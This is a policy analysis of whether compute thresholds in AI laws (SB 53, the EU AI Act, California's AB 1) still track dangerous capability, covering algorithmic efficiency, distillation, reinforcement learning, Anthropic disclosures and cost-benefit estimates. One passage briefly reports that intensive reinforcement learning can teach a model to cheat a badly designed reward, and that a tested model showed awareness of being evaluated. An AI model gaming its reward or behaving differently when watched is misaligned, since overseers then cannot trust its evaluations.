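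## Does training compute still track dangerous capability?

The enacted laws all start from training compute, so they assume that a model trained with more operations is likely to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous. A fixed threshold also works only if the compute required for a dangerous ability stays roughly constant, or falls slowly enough for legislators to update the threshold. Until 2024, larger training runs produced more capable models fairly reliably. But the compute needed for any given ability was falling even then, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that the link between compute and capability has weakened further.

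### The record up to 2024

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. When they chose the model size well for each compute budget, loss fell along a simple curve:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

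Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Developers could forecast a larger run's results before paying for it, and for several years they mostly got what they expected. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and correctly answered 44 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate and answered 86 percent correctly.

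That comparison exaggerates the effect of compute, because OpenAI also improved its data and methods between the two models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, against 60 percent for Gopher, which shows that such choices can improve ability without more compute. Compute predicted ability better when developers used similar methods.

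### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, such as better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training settings. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improved about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

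If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs a third as many after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

This is well below the EU's threshold and less than 4% of the American one. At the 2024 price Heim and Koessler used, the cost of the run would fall from about $70 million to $2.6 million. Cheaper computation over the same three years would reduce it to about $1 million.

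The result is very sensitive to the rate of improvement:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |

More recent estimates, based on the benchmark scores of released models, are often higher, and some reach sixtyfold a year. They vary widely with the choice of models and statistical method, so sixtyfold is a weak basis for policy. The newer estimates may also include gains from distillation and reinforcement learning, which the 2024 estimate mostly leaves out. This broader measure is probably more relevant to legislators, because the danger a model poses doesn't depend on which technique produced it.

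There are signs that pretraining itself has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

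However, loss figures alone can't separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI used a small sample of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, and that capability scores have not accelerated to match.

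### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation lets a small model learn a skill from a larger one with much less compute than it would need to discover the skill itself. The larger model can write out every step of a difficult argument for as many problems as the developer wants, whereas ordinary web text seldom includes all the steps.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam after reinforcement learning alone, and 73 percent after training on examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

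DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each and the student went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had already used for pretraining. A regulator looking only at the student's total compute would hardly notice the change.

DeepSeek's experiment concerned mathematics, where a teacher model can produce correct solutions in bulk and a program can check them. A student model that has learned to solve exam problems may still be unable to troubleshoot a virology experiment. To distil that ability, a developer needs a teacher that has it and will answer questions about virology. Safeguards on the teacher therefore offer some protection against distillation by outsiders, but none against distillation by the teacher's own developer.

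### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, as OpenAI did with o1, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. The table lists some of both companies' losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.

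| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to explain. OpenAI described it as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it had the lowest loss of the four, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss indicates the least a model can do but does not limit how capable further training can make it.

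Public data show a similar break. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining.

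In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving faster in 2024 but Anthropic's didn't. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, a regulator who had calibrated a compute threshold on one company's models would have misjudged the other's for about a year.

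Existing laws already count reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, which makes these results less of a problem for those laws. But total compute would still be a poor measure of capability if an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds much more ability than one spent on pretraining. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 suggests that it does, though OpenAI has not published the compute totals needed to calculate the difference.

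Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, partly because a developer can obtain it before reinforcement learning begins. Loss would also reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost and get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. It could do this, for example, by changing how it ends pretraining.

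Kaplan also worries that a rule restricting only pretraining may lead companies to put smaller pretrained models through very intensive reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that had gone through its later training together. Models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan admits that the evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. But it raises the possibility that larger training runs produce models that are both more capable and better behaved, which would make compute a worse proxy for danger than for ability.

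### More computation per answer

A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working exploit for a piece of software in 5 percent of its attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and a million tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts take about 10^19 operations. These operations don't count toward the US training threshold, and they equal about one ten-millionth of it.

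Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for a dangerous ability.

Asking a model the same question many times helps more if the user can recognise a good answer. A hacker can run each exploit and see which one works, but someone who asks for 50 protocols for growing a virus would need a laboratory and months of work to find out which are right. Extra inference therefore probably weakens the link between training compute and danger more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, as does reinforcement learning with automatic scoring.

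Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### McCandlish's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who works at the company, wrote that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) describes his post. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, attributes the figure to the company.

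McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. On the same day, according to 机器之心, Kaplan said a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

The disclosure is the most direct evidence yet against the American threshold, because two researchers who helped establish the scaling laws now say that compute is a poor guide to how fast frontier AI is advancing. McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation, and that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes its training is more efficient, so the company is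 not arguing for lighter rules on itself.

But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and no accounting method. He clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A regulator would still need to know whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as the European Commission requires, and whether any of the models learned from a larger one that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

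"Most" also allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. In the same thread, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26, with about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, and that several Opus models fell below it. He bases these guesses on prices, chip speeds and published losses. He had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and now considers a figure about four times lower, which suggests that even a well-informed outsider's estimate can be off by roughly that factor.

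It was less surprising that earlier models fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In a 2025 message that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic has since released far more capable models, but most of those from 2026 stayed below the threshold.

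Other developers seem to have used more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 was more capable than Grok 4 and used less than a fifth of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, a fivefold reduction takes about a year and a half, so Anthropic need not have made an exceptional discovery. Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A regulator who used compute to rank these models by capability would have put several of them in the wrong order.

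The practical effect in California depends on those missing figures. Anthropic has enough revenue that training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer under SB 53. A company that stayed at the frontier with every training run below that threshold would have no obligations under the law.

### How defenders can respond

Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that new dangers will appear first in the largest training runs. Better algorithms help whoever uses them, so if two companies adopt the same threefold improvement, the one that trains with ten times as much compute stays well ahead. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a new network design saves about 10 percent at 10^20 operations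 but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, small developers will catch up more slowly than the average efficiency figures imply.

Distillation fits this argument too, because the smaller model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. If training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, there was a chance to examine the ability under the law before it spread to smaller models. That helps little if the teacher is an internal model that nobody outside the company has tested, or if it also fell below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a third of the EU threshold, and DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

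The claim about the largest runs is therefore plausible for the best models and for abilities nobody has seen before. It is a much weaker justification for a fixed threshold for an ability such as helping a novice make a known weapon, because once the best models have that ability, the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year.

Another response is to count compute more broadly. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, even though most of its finished models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Compute may therefore remain a way to identify frontier companies after it stops being a way to identify frontier models, which favours the company-wide approach of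 Ball and Ramakrishnan.

Counting more of the compute behind each model, such as by adding a teacher model's compute to its student's, would close some gaps, but it would also cover more harmless models and require records that are harder to check. It wouldn't correct for better algorithms either. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a broader count that made every total ten times higher would offset only about two years of gains.

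The defenders' remaining argument is that a screen doesn't have to be exact. If it selects a few harmless models for testing, their developers lose some money and time. Ansari finds that even writers who want rules on inference mostly accept training compute as a first screen, provided that regulators don't rely on it alone. This argument holds up well against the complaint that compute ranks models in the wrong order, since a screen only has to get the dangerous ones into the group selected for testing. But it doesn't adequately answer McCandlish's disclosure. Missing an obscure model now and then is tolerable, but a threshold of 10^26 is missing some of the most capable models in the world. That threshold now looks too high to work as a screen, though a lower one might still work for a few years.

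### Results that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement persists because developers keep their training compute totals secret. If the main developers gave regulators a total for each model released since 2023, counted in the same way, along with its scores on tests of biological and cyber abilities, anyone with access to the data could check how many of the dangerous models were trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations. General capability indexes such as Epoch AI's can't show this, because a model may improve greatly at programming without becoming more useful to someone who wants to grow a pathogen.

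The most useful number would be the delay between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model above the compute threshold and first appearing in one below it. A delay of two years would give a government time to respond and would largely justify using compute as an early warning. If the delay were three months, or if models below the threshold sometimes showed the ability first, legislators would need another trigger.

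Developers could also run experiments that separate the causes. A company could take one pretrained model, apply increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and run the same weapons-related tests at each stage. This would show how much ability each computing operation adds after pretraining compared with during it. The company could also distil a model that does well on those tests into student models of several sizes and see whether the dangerous skills carry over as mathematical skills do. Repeating each test with ten and a hundred times the usual amount of reasoning would show how much of the gap between a small model and a large one an attacker could close by having the small model reason longer about each answer.

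## Where the compute line should lie

A law that keeps training compute as its first filter needs a threshold. Both thresholds now in use date from late 2023 and fit the models of that time better than today's. In 2026, Anthropic proposed that the United States adopt the lower one, 10^25 operations, for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden much smaller companies.

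### How governments chose 10^25 and 10^26

When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, GPT-4 was probably the largest model on the market. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold was almost five times higher, so it covered no existing model and could apply only to the next generation.

EU negotiators agreed on their threshold that December. By then, Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the startup Inflection had reported almost exactly 10^25 FLOP for its second model. The European Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The EU therefore meant to cover the best existing models, unlike the United States, which had set its threshold for the next generation.

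Neither government derived its number from a study of danger, and Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for either. Both are round powers of ten, and nobody has shown that a model just above one of them can do something dangerous that a model just below it can't. CSIS notes that American legislators took their high threshold from the executive order. xAI's Grok 3 crossed that threshold in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53.

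### Forecasts of how many models will cross

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more and chips improve. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how fast the number of covered models will grow.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26 FLOP (90 percent ranges). Kumar and Manning modelled how future releases would be distributed across levels of training compute, then counted those above each threshold. They used Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which includes models that set a new state of the art, attracted many users or cost a great deal to train.

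Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) builds a similar forecast in four steps:

1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Use the record from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how far other models fall below the largest one, and adjust for how many developers stay close to the leader.
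3. Project the total number of notable models, which grows 18 percent a year in the median scenario.
4. Draw that many models at random from the projected distribution and count those above the threshold.

Epoch AI ran these steps for three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
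| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises quickly because only the largest training runs reached that level in 2025, but by 2030 it would be average. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP delays this by about a year, and the median forecast still has more than 100 models above that level by 2030.

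In the first few years, Epoch AI's forecast depends mainly on how many developers keep up with the leader. Later it depends more on the total number of notable models and on how compute is distributed among them. That distribution has varied enough from year to year to change the forecast twofold.

Both forecasts probably miss some models that a law would cover. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but it classed only 156 of them as notable. Its count of notable models will also fall short at 10^25 as models of that size become ordinary. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's R1 is not counted separately from the model it was built on. On the other hand, the forecast does not account for the effect of regulation. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might stop at 9.9 × 10^25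 to stay outside the law.

### Comparing the forecasts with actual models

Epoch AI's published list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. It contains 33 models from twelve developers, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have numerical estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

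More recent data suggest that the largest training runs have grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. In December 2026, Our World in Data, which publishes charts of Epoch AI's figures, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about twice the estimate for Grok 3, which was released nineteen months before GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would have multiplied the total by eleven over that period. Grok 3 was unusually large for its time, so GPT-4 is a fairer starting point. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate grew about 45-fold in three and a half years, or roughly threefold a year.

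If these estimates are right, the number of models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 is probably below the median forecast of 30. McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 also suggests a lower number. But the database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so there is no reliable public count for either threshold.

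The available estimates are also rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch AI's 90 percent error ranges as a factor of 3 in either direction for confident estimates, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. A model with a likely estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore have used anything from 3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, to 3 × 10^26, which is above both. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

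The European Commission probably has a better count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because developers have to notify it about them. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their compute totals, so if California lowered its threshold, it might not know how many models it was adding.

### A threshold relative to the largest model

A law could cover every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far, instead of setting a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning estimate that this relative rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number crossing a fixed threshold would keep rising. Under the relative rule, a regulator could plan for a fairly steady workload.

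The table applies the rule to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Record-setting model | Its training compute | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^25 |

In December 2023, the relative threshold would have been half the EU's threshold. Today it would almost equal the American threshold of 10^26, so switching to this rule would do little to help legislators who think that threshold is too high.

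The rule can also exempt models for reasons unrelated to their danger. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Before Grok 3, the relative threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24, and the rule would have easily covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Grok 3, the same model would have been exempt because another company had finished a very large training run.

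Developers would find a relative threshold harder to plan for, since it depends on a rival's compute, which the rival may keep secret. A regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing a reference figure each year, but it would first need accurate compute totals from every leading developer.

Another version covers a fixed number of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A top-ten rule keeps the list short even if many developers catch up with the leader. In the aggressive scenario, 56 models released in 2030 have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The one-tenth rule would cover all 56, but a top-ten rule would leave most of them out, however dangerous they were.

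Better algorithms make either version more permissive over time. Suppose the largest run and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year. A model just under the one-tenth threshold then uses three times the compute of its counterpart a year earlier, and uses it three times as efficiently. It is equivalent to a run nine times larger than its counterpart's, but it is still exempt. A relative threshold, like the EU's moving standard for capabilities, is therefore better suited to finding new dangers than to controlling a known one.

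### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the 10^25 threshold with its size condition of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year. Anthropic bases these figures on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It says that amount may fall over time, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

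In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement.

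Sacks attacked the draft on X on 17 October, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, but in response to safety advocates, who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

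Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover developers of much weaker ones. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small companies, giving them a competitive advantage.

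His figure is about right for the largest model, GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI estimates at just under 10^27, but it is too high for leading models in general. McCandlish's post four days later is in effect Anthropic's reply, because some Claude models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. If Congress raised the threshold to 10^27, the new threshold would cover none of the models with published Epoch AI estimates, unless those estimates are too low.

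Sacks has a stronger case about the effects of using compute alone. At the 2024 price used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already included young companies such as Mistral and Inflection. It also included three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, though a law limited to general-purpose models might exclude them.

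Because of the size condition, most of this objection doesn't apply. A startup that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $60 million a year from AI and spends $100 million on research would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. Most Silicon Valley companies are far below its size thresholds of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

The claim that the law would eventually cover the startup is harder to dismiss. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, but AI revenues are growing much faster than prices. If the startup's revenue tripled each year, it would reach $540 million after two years and come under the law. By then the company would be large enough to pay for an audit, so this is a weak reason to reject the threshold now. It does justify reviewing the dollar amounts along with the compute figure, and Anthropic proposes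 that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

### California's AB 1

A California bill would bring the lower threshold into American law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would amend SB 53 to lower its model threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also place outside evaluators in large developers.

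The bill follows a review that Governor Newsom's administration published in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the review's proposals, such as baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment, but does not mention the compute threshold. Mowshowitz notes that AB 1 and a companion bill go further than the review in some places.

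AB 1 and Anthropic's framework use the same compute threshold but treat small companies differently. Anthropic's size condition determines whether the rules cover a developer, whereas SB 53's determines only who has the heavier duties. AB 1 still distinguishes large frontier developers, since Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that evaluators would be assigned to them. If the bill also keeps SB 53's lighter duties for other frontier developers, the startup in the example above would have to file reports in California but would be exempt under Anthropic's framework.

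Companies that adapt other developers' models have more reason to worry. Suppose a startup spends $50,000 fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B. SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, so the total would include the original 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below today's threshold of 10^26 but well above AB 1's. If a court decided that the startup had "trained" the model, the $50,000 project would make it a frontier developer under AB 1's threshold. The ambiguity already exists, but at today's threshold it affects few downloadable models. Legislators could remove it with a rule like the EU's one-third limit.

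*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes AB 1 as extending the state's rules to more companies. Epoch AI's list suggests which ones. Of the twelve developers with a model above 10^25 in mid-2025, ten had no numerical estimate above 10^26. The ten included Mistral, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco, as well as OpenAI and Google, which have since trained larger models.

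Congress could still override California. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. It uses the 10^26 threshold, so if it became law, the higher number would apply nationally whatever California decided.

### Weighing extra costs against a missed danger

Maldonado gives no amount for the compliance tax she describes, and EconoTimes reports no figure from Sacks. There appears to be no published estimate of what a frontier developer spends per model to comply with these laws. A calculation with hypothetical costs can still show which facts matter most.

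Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of complying:

dangerous models × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × loss > extra models × cost per model

Subtracting Kumar and Manning's figures for the two thresholds gives roughly 60 to 160 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028. Suppose there are 100, and one is dangerous. Without regulation, it has a 10 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Light duties, meaning transparency and incident reports, cost $100,000 per model and remove 5 percent of that chance. Full duties, which add a safety framework, testing and outside assessment, cost $5 million per model and remove 20 percent of it.

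| | Light duties | Full duties |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for 100 models | $10 million | $500 million |
| Expected benefit if a catastrophe costs $1 billion | $5 million | $20 million |
| Expected benefit if a catastrophe costs $100 billion | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Loss at which benefit equals cost | $2 billion | $25 billion |

Under these assumptions, neither set of duties pays for itself if a catastrophe causes $1 billion of property damage, the cutoff in SB 53. Both do if the loss is far more than $100 billion, as it could be in a serious engineered epidemic. Moving from light to full duties costs another $490 million and removes another 15 percent of the chance of catastrophe, which is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $33 billion. A legislator who is unsure how large the loss would be could reasonably apply the light duties at 10^25 and reserve the full ones for a smaller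 group.

The next table shows how large the loss would have to be to justify full duties when one assumption changes at a time. The starting value is $25 billion.

| Assumption | Range tried | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra models covered | 60 to 160 | $15 billion to $40 billion |
| Cost per model | $1 million to $20 million | $5 billion to $100 billion |
| Share of the chance removed | 50 percent to 5 percent | $10 billion to $100 billion |
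| Chance that the dangerous model contributes to a catastrophe | 50 percent to 1 percent | $5 billion to $250 billion |
| Expected number of dangerous models | 5 to 0.1 | $5 billion to $250 billion |

The answer depends much less on the number of extra models, which the forecasts estimate, than on how many of those models are dangerous and how likely they are to cause harm. This is why McCandlish's disclosure matters. If some of the world's most capable models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, the models that a lower threshold adds are much more likely to include a dangerous one than if they were all outdated.

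The formula leaves out two factors that depend on the number of models. One is how much attention the regulator can give each model. If the number of models rises from 30 to 130, each reviewer in an office of ten handles 13 models instead of three, and may miss a problem in the most dangerous one. Epoch AI concludes that governments with a fixed threshold will need either more capacity or a threshold that changes over time.

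The other is the effect on competition that worries Sacks. A $5 million compliance bill is 0.5 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 25 percent of a $20 million one. Some small companies would give up or stay just below the threshold, and their customers would have fewer alternatives to the largest laboratories. A size condition prevents most of this damage.

Whether a size condition also improves the balance of costs and benefits depends on how much of the danger comes from large companies' models. Suppose 40 of the 100 models belong to companies large enough to be covered. If every model is equally likely to be the dangerous one, exempting the other 60 cuts both the cost and the expected benefit by 60 percent, and the break-even loss stays at $25 billion. If the large companies' models carry 80 percent of the danger, the exemption still cuts the cost by 60 percent but cuts the expected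 benefit by only 20 percent, and the break-even loss falls to $12.5 billion. The second case is more plausible while the best-funded companies also have the best training methods. It becomes less plausible as those methods spread and a small company can train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations.

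## Which developers should face outside assessment

Outside assessment costs a developer far more than publishing a report. It also gives outsiders access to the company's most sensitive records, and few people are qualified to carry it out. Legislators can therefore reasonably require disclosure at one threshold and outside assessment at a higher one. Their bills differ widely on how much higher that threshold should be, what the assessors should judge and who should choose them.

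### Cost, secrecy and scarce assessors

Audits under the state frontier laws have no market price yet, but a hypothetical budget gives a rough idea of the cost. At $250 an hour, the top of the range Anthropic pays biology researchers, four auditors working for eight weeks would cost $320,000, and ten working all year would cost $5 million. The larger sum is 5 percent of a $100 million research budget but only 0.15 percent of a $3.3 billion one. Real bills would be higher because audit firms charge more than they pay their staff.

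Assessors also need access to confidential information. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would entitle compliance auditors to access unredacted documents, staff and systems. It would let the developer require them to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Even so, every outside team adds another way for trained parameters or the results of weapons tests to leak.

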